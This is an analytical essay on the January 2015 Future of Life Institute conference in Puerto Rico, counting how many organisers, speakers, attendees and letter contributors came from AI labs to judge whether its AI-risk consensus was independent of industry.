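# Industry at the January 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI, and whether its consensus was independent of the labs

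## The conference, the letter and the question of independence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit then less than a year old, held a private conference on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It was called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". On 11 January FLI published an open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", whose signatories asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and good for society. They included professors and people from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM.

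The meeting and the letter bear on a dispute about where the fear of AI catastrophe came from. Some critics call it industry hype. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives talk about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) to distract politicians from the harm their products already do. Others answer that academics and independent researchers warned about the danger before the companies had anything to sell. Katja Grace, a researcher who was in San Juan, writes in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she had been close to the people worrying about AI since 2009, "before any of the prominent AI companies existed".

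Both sides can cite the Puerto Rico conference. Kayser-Bril dates the executives' strategy to the spring of 2023, when the letter was already eight years old and many professors had signed it. But the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google already owned, helped organise the conference and signed the letter too. The letter is therefore good evidence for an academic origin only if the academics would have written it without them. Even then, it would settle only part of the dispute, because a letter from 2015 cannot show what executives did with the idea in 2023. One reader replied to Grace that nobody "invented" AI risk as hype, but that companies might well be "using" it that way now.

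### Four days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in May 2014 with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to its *Our history*. The participant biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) name five co-founders: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a developmental psychology researcher at Boston University; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Going by those biographies, none of them worked for an AI company, though Tallinn had invested in DeepMind.

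This was FLI's first conference. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that FLI had been planning it for at least six months, so planning began no later than the first days of July 2014, about two months after FLI's launch. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had also co-founded, organised it jointly with FLI. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the same university, reported in the week of the letter that Tallinn had paid for it.

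The programme, which survives in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), has five sessions of three hours each:

- Saturday morning was an overview, with one talk each on AI and the law, AI and economics, the route to human-level AI, and the long-term future.
- Late on Saturday afternoon the subject was the labour market, and how to collect the economic gains from AI without wrecking it.
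- On Sunday morning speakers took up whether anyone would build human-level AI, when, and by what means (ordinary engineering, say, or copying a brain into software).
- Late on Sunday afternoon came the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might leap far beyond human ability in a short and uncontrolled burst.
- Monday morning went to law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and what rules should govern military systems.

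Only the Sunday afternoon session had catastrophe as its main subject. Most of the weekend went to jobs, technical forecasts and liability, so describing the conference as a meeting about the end of the world is incomplete. In their outline for the Monday session, the organisers asked how legislation could best "protect the AI industry and consumers". This wording may reflect a real legal problem more than lobbying, since the next line concerns car makers facing thousands of lawsuits over a technology that might halve road deaths. Even so, a meeting of the industry's critics would not normally phrase the question that way, with the industry named before consumers.

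The letter came out six days after the conference ended. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it for FLI as the work of "top AI researchers from industry and academia", which openly acknowledged the companies' part in it. The letter had already circulated at the conference, according to one participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) reports that delegates signed it there. FLI attached a longer paper, the priorities document, with examples of the research the signatories had in mind.

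This was a modest outcome. Wired compared the meeting with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists agreed on safety standards for genetically modified organisms, and judged that Asilomar had produced "a much more concrete result". But four days after FLI released the letter, Elon Musk, who had spoken in the Sunday afternoon session, committed $10 million to the kind of research it recommended. FLI was to award the grants.

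### The industry in January 2015

Much of the AI industry of the 2020s did not yet exist at the time of the conference. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, eleven months later, and Anthropic in 2021. Kayser-Bril singles out the heads of these two companies for their part in the public warnings of 2023, but neither can have contributed to the letter as a company.

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in January 2014. Wired put the price at $400 million and the staff at 50, or about $8 million per person, and judged that the purchase gave Google the world's largest pool of deep learning specialists. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced most of the recent progress in AI. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu were all hiring AI researchers faster than ever before. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And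 Robotics*, Steve Omohundro (2015), an AI researcher who signed the letter, described billions of dollars in corporate investment during the previous year alone and cited a McKinsey forecast of more than $50 trillion in economic value by 2025.

The companies' AI work had produced speech recognition on Android phones, live translation in Skype, and self-driving cars that were still in development. DeepMind's main demonstration was a program that had taught itself to play the arcade game *Breakout*. The claim that academics spoke up before the labs had anything to sell is therefore only partly true. No company was selling a general-purpose AI system to the public, and a warning about superintelligence seems unlikely to have helped sell Android phones. But DeepMind's founders had already sold their company. Companies bidding against each other for a small number of researchers also had reason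 to care what those researchers and the public thought of them.

"The labs" here means companies doing AI research in January 2015. Those at the conference were Google (with DeepMind) and Vicarious, a start-up whose two co-founders both took part in the sessions. The signatories also included people from Microsoft, Facebook and IBM. The term excludes Musk's companies, SpaceX and Tesla, as well as the venture capital firm Founders Fund and the consultancy McKinsey, although all of them had people in San Juan. It therefore helps to count industry both narrowly, including only people the labs employed, and widely, adding those from other companies, investment firms and consultancies.

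Both counts are inexact because some people worked in both academia and industry. Laurent Orseau's conference biography begins with his post as an associate professor in Paris and mentions Google DeepMind, which he had joined in September 2014, only in its last sentence. Geoffrey Hinton signed the letter as "University of Toronto and Google Inc."

### What independence would mean

A statement is independent of the labs, in the sense that matters here, if its authors would have made it in much the same words without the labs' people, money or influence. Nobody can observe what would have happened in January 2015 without DeepMind, so the evidence has to come from four things that leave traces.

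Independence of people concerns who organised the meeting, who came and who signed, and the evidence is lists of names and employers. Independence of text concerns who wrote the words, and the evidence is credited authors, acknowledgements, and resemblances to earlier publications by the same people. Independence of money concerns funding, investments and jobs, including jobs that participants took afterwards. Independence of prior belief concerns whether the academics held these views before the labs joined the discussion, and the evidence is in the dates.

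A statement can be independent in some of these four ways but not in others, as an invented case shows. Twelve dentists, all on university salaries, publish a statement recommending sugar-free chewing gum after meals. A gum manufacturer paid for the hotel where they met, and one of its staff wrote the draft, in which the dentists changed only the punctuation. Someone who checked only the signatures would find twelve independent experts, even though the money and the text came from the manufacturer. If seven of the twelve had recommended sugar-free gum in journals ten years earlier, before the manufacturer existed, then the company did not give those seven the belief. But it may have chosen which of the dentists' many opinions to support with a hotel, a draft and a press release.

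That last possibility is the awkward one for Puerto Rico, because an interested party can influence how a view fares without having invented it. But a lab employee's name on a committee list proves only that he had the opportunity to influence the outcome.

It is also unclear which way the labs would have pushed. In the hype story, industry wants the danger to sound enormous, but a company that fears regulation or bad publicity might prefer a calm letter, and the organisers said they wanted calm. Krakovna told Popular Science that FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter and the priorities document, said the letter was partly meant to counter the press's obsession with superintelligence, which he called "not that big of a worry for us". Selman was a professor and Krakovna a student,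 so the mild tone does not prove that anyone from Google had reviewed the draft. It does make it harder to treat the letter as industry scaremongering, and somewhat harder to cite it as an academic alarm.

### The surviving records

FLI invited no journalists and told none about the meeting in advance. It also announced that the meeting would run under "Chatham House Rules", by which it meant that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". The actual Rule, as written by the London policy institute Chatham House, instead lets participants use whatever they hear, provided that they reveal neither who said it nor who else was there.

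FLI's version was stricter than the real Rule about reporting what was said, but FLI ended up far more open about who took part than the Rule allows. Under the real Rule, a delegate could have reported that someone found the draft letter too alarming, without giving a name or employer. Under FLI's version, even that would have needed the speaker's consent. The organisers refused to give Popular Science a full list of attendees in January 2015, but FLI has since published the programme with speakers' names, a booklet of biographies, and a captioned group photograph. Outsiders therefore know a lot about who was there but rather little about what they said to each other, so they can check who attended much better than they can check what influence those people had.

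The lists are incomplete. The writer Sam Harris is in the photograph but has no biography in the booklet, while Betsy Masiello, a senior manager for public policy at Google, has a biography but is not in the photograph. Aguirre was behind the camera and was edited into the picture. A careful count needs both sources, because a biography shows that FLI expected someone to attend, and a face in the photograph shows that the person was there that day.

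Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, told FLI's subscribers at the start of February that many speakers had posted their talks, and FLI's conference page now has slides for 13 of the 17. The missing slides are from the talks by Musk, Demis Hassabis, and two law professors, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the only talk by anyone from Google, and Google also declined to make him available to Wired that month. The public therefore has almost no record, in the largest lab's own words, of what it told the meeting. Tallinn's talk offers a second-hand glimpse. He recalled Hassabis showing him the *Breakout* program over lunch, and said that part of him had felt he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

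Slides cover only a fraction of the weekend. The organisers planned talks of about twenty minutes, so the 13 talks with slides would have taken a little over four of the fifteen hours of sessions. Most of the remaining session time was panel discussion. Each of the two full days also had more than two hours for "free play" and breakout groups on the beach, and FLI posted no notes from those.

The letter is better preserved. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps it online as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). That page is now dated 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter's release, so the dates on FLI's web pages are a poor guide to when things happened. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, ran the letter in its magazine that year, also as *Research Priorities for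 Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), so the online version can be compared with a printed copy. The priorities document also survives.

These are finished texts, though, and it is hard to tell from them how people argued over the wording. The published record would look the same whether someone from a lab had informally talked a professor out of a stronger sentence or the professors had wanted a milder one without the labs' influence.

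## Who came, who organised and who spoke

FLI published two lists of the people in San Juan, so anyone can count how many worked in industry. The counting takes an afternoon, but it is harder to classify someone who has three jobs or whose biography leaves out the relevant employer.

On the day the letter was released, Galef (2015) announced in *AI Conference* that the meeting had brought together "leading AI builders from academia and industry", but he did not say how many came from each.

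### Two lists and some rules

The participant file from the Future of Life Institute has 77 short biographies, and the caption under the group photograph has 79 names. The two lists share 72 people, which makes 84 people in all. Benja Fallenstein, Nicholas Hay, Christof Koch, Betsy Masiello and Luke Nosek have a biography but are missing from the photograph. Sam Harris, Mason Hartman, JB Straubel, Sam Teller, Riva-Melissa Tez, Marilyn Thompson and Susan Young are in the photograph but have no biography.

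The main count classifies people by their main job in January 2015, using the biographies because the caption doesn't list employers. Where a biography omits the person's employer at the time, the conference programme often lists it. Anyone with jobs at both a lab and a university is counted under the lab, so Laurent Orseau is counted under DeepMind rather than his university in Paris. Former jobs, later jobs and investments do not count.

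The programme is needed to count the lab employees, because the biographies alone identify only 11 of the 13. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, but his biography covers only his studies, some unspecified commercial work and his doctoral research on "theoretical models of super intelligent machines". Dileep George's biography names two of his earlier employers but not Vicarious, the company he was representing.

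Attendees came from industry, the universities and organisations concerned with existential risk. The existential risk organisations were FLI itself, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe.

| Main job in January 2015 | People | Who |
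|---|---|---|
| Google, apart from DeepMind | 7 | Agüera y Arcas, Chang, Choi, Crossan, Masiello, Sutskever, Walker |
| DeepMind | 4 | Hassabis, Legg, Orseau, Suleyman |
| Vicarious | 2 | George, Phoenix |
| Narrow count | 13 of 77 (17%) | |
| Other companies | 6 | Bach (entrepreneur), Mallah (Cambridge Semantics), Musk (SpaceX, Tesla), Putman (Nanotronics Imaging), Reilly (Turing Inc.), Vassar (MetaMed) |
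| Investment firms | 3 | Chandaria (Amplitude Capital), Nosek and VanDevender (Founders Fund) |
| Consultancies | 1 | Manyika (McKinsey) |
| Wide count | 23 of 77 (30%) | |
| Existential-risk organisations | 14 | Armstrong, Bostrom, Dewey, Ord, Sandberg, Tilli (FHI); Fallenstein, Grace, Muehlhauser, Soares, Yudkowsky (MIRI); Kramár (FLI); Ó hÉigeartaigh (CSER); Tallinn |
| Universities | 35 | Professors and researchers, and five graduate students |
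| Other organisations, or no clear employer | 5 | Anders, Jacobstein, Koch, Legassick, Lempel |

FHI and CSER belong to universities, so one could fairly count their seven people as academics. That would bring academia to 42 of 77, a little over half.

The proportions in the photograph are almost the same. Masiello is not in it, so 12 of the 79 people pictured worked for labs (15%). The wide count is at least 22 (28%), because Nosek is also missing but Straubel, a Tesla executive, is present. It could be higher, because the caption does not show where several of the others worked. Masiello and Nosek may well have been in San Juan. Judging by its file name, the photograph was taken on Sunday 4 January, and anyone who had left early or was elsewhere at the time would be missing from it.

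### The hard cases

Jaan Tallinn is the hardest person to classify. He helped to build Skype, co-founded the medical research company MetaMed, invested in DeepMind, co-founded both FLI and CSER, and paid for the conference. The organisers billed him as "Skype founder". The table lists him with the existential-risk organisations because his biography is mostly about those he had founded or was funding, and it mentions no salaried job at a company. Counting him as an investor instead would make the wide count 24. Michael Vassar, who also co-founded MetaMed, is in the company rows because his biography gives no other current occupation.

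Richard Mallah headed AI research at Cambridge Semantics, a firm that sold software for combining a business's data. He was also a member of FLI and one of the conference's local organisers. He counts as industry under the rule about main jobs, though he was probably in San Juan more for FLI than for his employer. Cambridge Semantics might even count as a lab on a strict reading, as might Turing Inc., which Michele Reilly had founded to offer machine learning to medicine. Including both would raise the narrow count to 15. They are excluded because the dispute concerns companies trying to build far more capable AI, and these two were applying existing methods to business and medical problems.

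The programme lists Joscha Bach under MIT, but his biography describes him as "working as an entrepreneur in Berlin". The table follows the biography.

Sean Legassick's biography covers his past work as a software developer and gives no employer for January 2015. In October 2017 he co-wrote DeepMind's announcement of a new research unit, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), as one of the unit's two leaders. According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group*, he had previously been a policy adviser to DeepMind, but the article gives no start date, so he could have begun before the San Juan conference or well after it. If he began before, DeepMind had five people there and the narrow count is 14. Both counts exclude him because the date is unknown.

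Two participants had left Google before the conference, Daniel Dewey for FHI and Nate Soares for MIRI. It would be odd to count them for Google, since leaving the company for a small institute concerned about the risks of AI does not suggest loyalty to it. They may have kept friends and habits of thought from their time there, but the other participants also had friends and habits of thought that could influence them.

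Several academics also had business interests. Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT professor who studies the digital economy, was a director of or adviser to several technology firms. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was chief scientist at a company that ran prediction markets. Marin Soljačić had co-founded a company to develop wireless power, Adrian Weller invested in start-ups, and Alexander Wissner-Gross had founded, managed or advised four technology companies. Adding these five to the wide count, along with Tallinn, Legassick and the two former Google employees, gives 32 of 77, or 42%, so industry is in the minority even when nearly every doubtful case is counted as industry.

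### Whom Google sent

Eleven of the 13 lab employees in San Juan worked for Google, including the four at DeepMind. Neither list has anyone known to have been working for Microsoft, Facebook, IBM or Baidu at the time. Google also had the largest group of any employer, compared with seven people from Oxford, six of them from FHI, and six from MIT.

Three of the seven who did not work at DeepMind were technical staff. Ilya Sutskever was a research scientist who worked on neural networks and had done his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a former Microsoft engineer, worked on machine learning. Nancy Chang worked on getting search software to interpret the meaning of sentences.

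Galef's phrase "AI builders" does not fit the other four. Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, managed its legal team worldwide and advised its board. He had earlier prosecuted technology crimes for the US Department of Justice. Betsy Masiello led strategic planning for the public policy team. Charina Choi, who had come to Google from the White House science office, led executive communications for research and was "working to craft Google's vision and strategy for artificial intelligence". Steve Crossan led the company's social impact work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

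Walker's presence, at least, has an innocent explanation. The programme had a whole morning on law and ethics, Google was developing self-driving cars, and the organisers put Walker on that morning's panel. A lawyer from a company that might be sued would have been useful in a discussion of who is liable when a driverless car kills someone. But Masiello, Choi and Crossan had no listed part in any session, and Google did not need them there if it wanted only to talk about research. Nor did it have much reason to send Sutskever if its only aim was to keep regulators away. The mix of attendees suggests that by January 2015 Google saw the long-term future of AI as a question of policy and reputation as well as science.

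This is only a suggestion, because the biographies do not show whether Google chose its delegates or FLI asked for them by name. FLI wanted lawyers and economists at the conference, and it may have wanted a company's policy staff for the same reason. Choi's job title also does not show that she read the draft letter as a communications manager would. The records show only that she was at a meeting where the draft circulated.

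Google's chief lawyer and a policy manager attended, but none of the biographies in the file belongs to a serving regulator. The closest was David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had run the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau for nearly four years and had earlier spent more than 25 years with a public interest law firm. He spoke on the Monday morning, and Walker sat on the panel that followed. Vladeck was probably the person there most likely to object to a statement that suited companies too well, but no one has published what he said.

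### The organising committee

The labs had a much larger share of the organising committee than of the attendees. The Future of Life Institute's "scientific organizing committee" for the conference had eleven members. Five came from companies: DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. The other six were professors: Brynjolfsson and Max Tegmark of MIT, Francesca Rossi of Padova, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London.

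The labs held five of the committee's eleven seats, or 45%. They would have held two if their share of the committee had matched their share of the biographies. FLI's list also understates Google's presence. Google employed four of the eleven members, but the list describes three of them only as "Founder, DeepMind" and names Google just once, beside Norvig.

Horvitz and Norvig are in neither the participant file nor the photograph. Both signed the letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), but people could sign without attending the conference. They may have advised by email or done little more than lend their names. Of the nine committee members known to have attended, three were from the labs.

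No minutes are public, so it is hard to say how much power a seat on the scientific committee carried. Such committees usually choose the subjects and suggest speakers, and seven of the nine members who came gave a talk or sat on a panel. The committee may have picked its own members to speak, or FLI may have recruited the most prominent people it could find for the committee and wanted to hear from them too.

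The professors had a majority of one, so the labs could not have outvoted them if they all agreed, but needed only one professor's support to win a vote. Votes probably mattered little, though. FLI was a new organisation trying to get working AI researchers to talk about risk, and it would have been embarrassed if DeepMind had walked out of its conference on the future of AI. That gave DeepMind's founders some influence over the meeting, whether or not they used it.

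Seven local organisers worked alongside the committee: Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, János Kramár, Mallah and Susan Young. Mallah was the only one with a known company job, and none is known to have worked for a lab. The two groups had 17 members in total, counting Tegmark once, and 29% of them were from the labs. Whether or not the local organisers are included, the labs made up a larger share of the organisers than of the attendees.

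The committee had nobody from MIRI or FHI, and Tegmark was its only member from FLI. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had warned of the dangers of AI, was not a member, and neither was Tallinn. FLI seems to have wanted established AI researchers to lead the conference, rather than people already known for warning about AI. Many established AI researchers worked at companies in January 2015, so an organiser with that aim would have invited company people even if it had no wish to please the companies.

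### The programme

The programme has 17 talks, not counting the welcome. Lab employees gave two of them, Hassabis and George. Including James Manyika of McKinsey and Elon Musk makes four, and including Tallinn would make five. The organisers also named 15 panellists, three of them lab employees. Brynjolfsson, Richard Sutton and Ryan Calo each gave a talk and sat on a panel, so 29 people filled these 32 places.

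| Session | Talks and panel places | Lab employees | Others in the wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic impact | 7 | 1 (Phoenix) | 1 (Manyika) |
| Human-level AI: how and when? | 7 | 2 (Hassabis, George) | 2 (Bach, Mallah) |
| Intelligence explosion | 8 | 1 (Legg) | 1 (Musk) |
| Law and ethics | 6 | 1 (Walker) | 0 |

Each session after the overview had someone from a lab. The organisers seem to have made sure the companies had a voice on every subject, though with so few sessions it could have happened by chance.

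The labs were most prominent on the Sunday morning, when their speakers gave two of the three talks on whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, gave the third. The subject mattered to the letter because the risk is urgent only if very capable AI is a real prospect. The labs knew more than anyone about how their own work was going, but they also had a commercial reason to sound hopeful, since investors and recruits prefer a company that expects to succeed.

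However, in their outline for that morning, the organisers asked participants to leave aside what would happen after human-level AI arrived, whether machines would have goals, and ethical questions, all of which were left for the afternoon. So neither of the labs' talks was supposed to be about danger. Hassabis may have discussed it anyway, but nobody outside the room can tell without his slides.

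The afternoon session on the intelligence explosion had four speakers, none of whom worked for a lab: Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Legg sat on the panel with Shanahan, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Legg, a company employee, was unlikely to be the most alarmed panellist, because Vinge had written in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era", and Yudkowsky had helped to found the study of how to make such AI friendly.

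### Elon Musk's part

The narrow and wide counts for that afternoon differ because of Musk. His companies made rockets and cars, so the narrow count excludes him. He was also the most famous person at the conference and had already expressed worry about AI in public. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), quotes Musk recommending *Superintelligence* on Twitter with the comment that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk and Tallinn, both technology entrepreneurs, gave half the talks in the one session about catastrophe.

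This makes it hard to call the session purely academic, but it does not make it the labs' session either. The rocket manufacturer who told AI researchers that their work might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons was not promoting his rocket business, though he may have had other interests.

The timing of Musk's $10 million gift matters more than his twenty-minute talk. According to Soares's *An Astounding Year* (MIRI, 2015), the researchers agreed first, and Musk gave the money because he was impressed by how fast they had come round. SuperSummary's study guide, paraphrasing Tegmark's later book *Life 3.0*, instead presents the announcement of the gift as the climax of the conference itself. The public announcement came ten days after the conference ended. If delegates already knew of the gift on the Sunday, some of them were agreeing that their field needed more research while Musk was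 offering to pay for it. A study guide's summary is weak evidence that they knew, and it may have combined two separate events.

### What the shares show

Put side by side, the counts look like this.

| Group | Size | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with biographies | 77 | 13 (17%) | 23 (30%) |
| Organising committee | 11 | 5 (45%) | 5 (45%) |
| Talks | 17 | 2 (12%) | 4 (24%) |
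| Named panel places | 15 | 3 (20%) | 5 (33%) |
| Everyone on the programme | 29 | 5 (17%) | 9 (31%) |

The labs' share of the people on the programme was the same as their share of the people with biographies, so they were not overrepresented on the programme, even though they had five committee members. But a company that wanted to shape the meeting quietly would care more about which subjects came up and whom the organisers invited than about who spoke, and the table does not cover either. The figures for the smaller groups also need some caution, because one more lab employee on the committee would have changed the labs' share of it by nine percentage points.

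A bigger problem is that a head count gives a graduate student the same weight as Google's general counsel. It also includes lawyers, economists, philosophers and a psychologist, most of whom would have deferred to others on how close human-level AI was. The labs' share of the people best placed to judge that was much higher than 17%. Going by the biographies and the programme, the file has about ten professors working in AI or machine learning (Thomas Dietterich, Mitchell, Michael Osborne, David Parkes, Tomaso Poggio, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Shanahan and Sutton). The labs had seven technical people (Agüera y Arcas, Chang, George, Hassabis, Legg, Orseau and Sutskever), or 41% of the combined 17. Some people would also count the graduate students or the researchers at MIRI, which would lower that share. Still, by this standard the labs' five seats on a committee of eleven look roughly proportionate.

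The labs also had results to show. Poggio, an MIT professor who studies the brain and machine learning, is in the front row of the photograph. In October 2014, Khatchadourian recounts, he predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe what was in a picture. The following month Google announced a system that did this, with captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio was not persuaded, and called the results automatic associations between objects and words, without understanding. Delegates who arrived in San Juan a few weeks later had just seen a company beat a professor's forecast by about two decades, and such a result could do more to change their minds than the presence of another ten Google employees.

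The head count may also overstate the labs' influence, because it records people's employers and not their opinions. Legg counts as industry here, but he had written a doctoral thesis about superintelligent machines before he had a company to promote. Google may have had no influence on the opinions he gave on the Sunday panel.

### Who had to be persuaded

The quarrel that Tegmark feared at the conference was apparently between people who built AI, whether at universities or companies, and people who worried about it. He told Khatchadourian, "These are not people who are usually in the same room," and said that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Khatchadourian describes the participants as a mix of AI practitioners, legal scholars and members of the "A.I. safety" community. The Future of Humanity Institute likewise listed AI safety researchers separately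 from AI researchers "from academia and industry".

Soares was already worried about superintelligent machines. He "stepped off the plane expecting to field objections" to the idea that they were a serious risk, but met what he called a "rapidly-formed consensus". MIRI had prepared a set of papers on its technical work for the conference. By his estimate, fewer than five people in the world had been working full-time on making advanced AI safe in the summer of 2014, so Google's delegation was more than twice the size of that field. By his account, the smaller group still came to persuade the larger one, which came round to its view. MIRI continued talking to DeepMind and Vicarious afterwards.

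If Soares is right, at least some of the influence in San Juan ran from the existential-risk organisations to the labs, the reverse of the hype story, in which companies spread the idea to everyone else. But Soares wrote six months later, in a post to MIRI's supporters on the day before its summer fundraiser, when a story about sudden success was useful to him, and Tegmark was the conference's host. Neither had much reason to remember the delegates who stayed unconvinced, and FLI's secrecy rule discouraged those delegates from correcting the account.

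The order of the sessions may have helped. Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom's session began, people were ready to listen to each other. It was the fourth of five, so sceptical academics would already have spent a day and a half agreeing with strangers on less contentious topics, and two afternoons on the beach.

The value of the consensus also depends on which critics were absent. Khatchadourian interviewed several critics of Bostrom's position. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the debate to religion. None of the three is in the participant file or the photograph. FLI may have invited them without success,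 or it may not have invited them.

The absence of sceptics had little to do with industry, since Feigenbaum was an academic and Lanier worked for one of the labs, but it could have affected the outcome more than industry's share of the attendees did. Replacing all 13 lab employees with professors who already agreed with Russell would have made the meeting entirely independent of the labs but no harder to persuade. FLI might have had no consensus to publish if 13 people who thought like Feigenbaum had taken those places.

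## Who wrote the letter and what it says

Lab employees could have attended the San Juan conference without influencing the letter, or written it without attending, so authorship needs a separate check. The evidence for this is the credits that FLI printed, the dates inside the documents and a comparison of the surviving versions.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two texts, an open letter and a priorities document. The letter is about 450 words long and has no author's name on it, only a request to send questions to Max Tegmark. The priorities document is twelve pages long, including about four pages of references, and its first footnote is the best record of who did the work.

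### The credits

According to that footnote in the Future of Life Institute's version of 23 January 2015, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drafted the initial version, with "major input" from János Kramár and Richard Mallah. Seventeen other named people and "many others" gave "valuable feedback".

| Credit | People | Lab employees | Others in the wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 3 | 0 | 0 |
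| Major input | 2 | 0 | 1 (Mallah) |
| Feedback | 17 | 3 (George, Hassabis, Horvitz) | 1 (Manyika) |
| All | 22 | 3 (14%) | 2, for a wide count of 5 (23%) |

None of the three drafters worked for a company. Russell and Tegmark were professors (Tegmark was also FLI's president), and Dewey, the former Google employee, held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at FHI. Dewey may have done more than a third of the work. A website entry by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) credits a member of its staff, presumably Dewey, as "technical agenda author" for the conference. Oxford also lists the FLI document under his name alone, but universities tend to list their own people's work that way.

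The footnote is in the priorities document, not the letter, but this makes little difference. Twelve of the letter's fifteen sentences also appear, with small changes, in the document's introduction, and the Future of Humanity Institute names the same three men as the first drafters of both.

The letter's citation gives the false impression that the labs wrote most of it. *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of 2015, in the same issue as a revised version of the priorities document. The magazine's citation, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*, lists ten authors, six of whom worked for labs: Horvitz of Microsoft, DeepMind's three founders, and the two founders of Vicarious. Tegmark and Dewey are not among the ten. These are the first ten names on FLI's list of signatories, in the same order, so the magazine seems to have mistaken the top of that list for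 a list of authors.

### Drafting, commenting and approving

Drafters have the most influence over a text like this because they choose its subjects and write the sentences others respond to. They may ignore commenters' objections and suggested additions. "Valuable feedback" could mean anything from spelling corrections to the removal of a page, and FLI has not published any of the comments.

A company with the right to approve the letter could have stopped it, but nothing FLI has published shows that any company had that power. The drafters did want signatures, though, and a commenter whose signature is valuable can often get a sentence changed by hinting that he might not sign. Few signatures mattered more to FLI in January 2015 than Demis Hassabis's, so his place among the 17 probably understates his influence.

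The labs' share of the credits is still much smaller than their share of the organising committee. The footnote names all six professors on the committee, two of them as drafters, but only two of the five company members, Hassabis and Horvitz. The other three, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Peter Norvig, all worked for Google. They may be among the "many others", although an organisation keen to show industry support had good reason to name them.

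The bibliography also indicates whose ideas went in. Six of its 95 entries are technical reports from MIRI, all cited in the long-term part. Russell is an author of five entries, including the textbook he wrote with Norvig. Horvitz has three, and James Manyika has two, both McKinsey reports. Hassabis and Dileep George have none. Citations are a crude measure of influence because they miss people who shaped the letter without publishing, such as someone who persuaded the drafters to drop a sentence. They do show that most of the long-term agenda came from people who were already working on the subject outside the labs.

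### Whether a draft existed before the meeting

A text of the letter existed by the end of the conference, because a participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website describes it as "circulated at the conference". Two details suggest that work on the priorities document began earlier. It cites a website on numerical methods with an access date of 27 November 2014, five weeks before the conference, though the drafters could have copied that entry from another bibliography. Three people would also have struggled to write eight pages with 95 references in a weekend that included fifteen hours of sessions.

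The third detail is a joke about lawsuits. In the programme for the Monday session on law, the Future of Life Institute imagined that self-driving cars would halve the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, and that their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The priorities document has the same joke with 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits. The programme also tells delegates when to arrive, so the organisers must have written it before the meeting. FLI therefore had the line that sounds most like a company lawyer's before Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, joined the Monday panel. He or a colleague could have supplied it earlier, but there is no sign of that.

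The meeting's effect on the document is much harder to establish. In the magazine version, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the document as drafted "with input from the attendees". FLI's announcement, by Galef, gave the conference's goal as identifying "promising research directions", which implies that the list was still open. Fifteen of the 17 commenters were in San Juan, but Horvitz and Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT are in neither the participant file nor the photograph, so some of the feedback probably came by email. The document cites a petition by scientists against autonomous weapons as consulted in January 2015, so someone was still working on the weapons paragraph around the time of the conference or just after.

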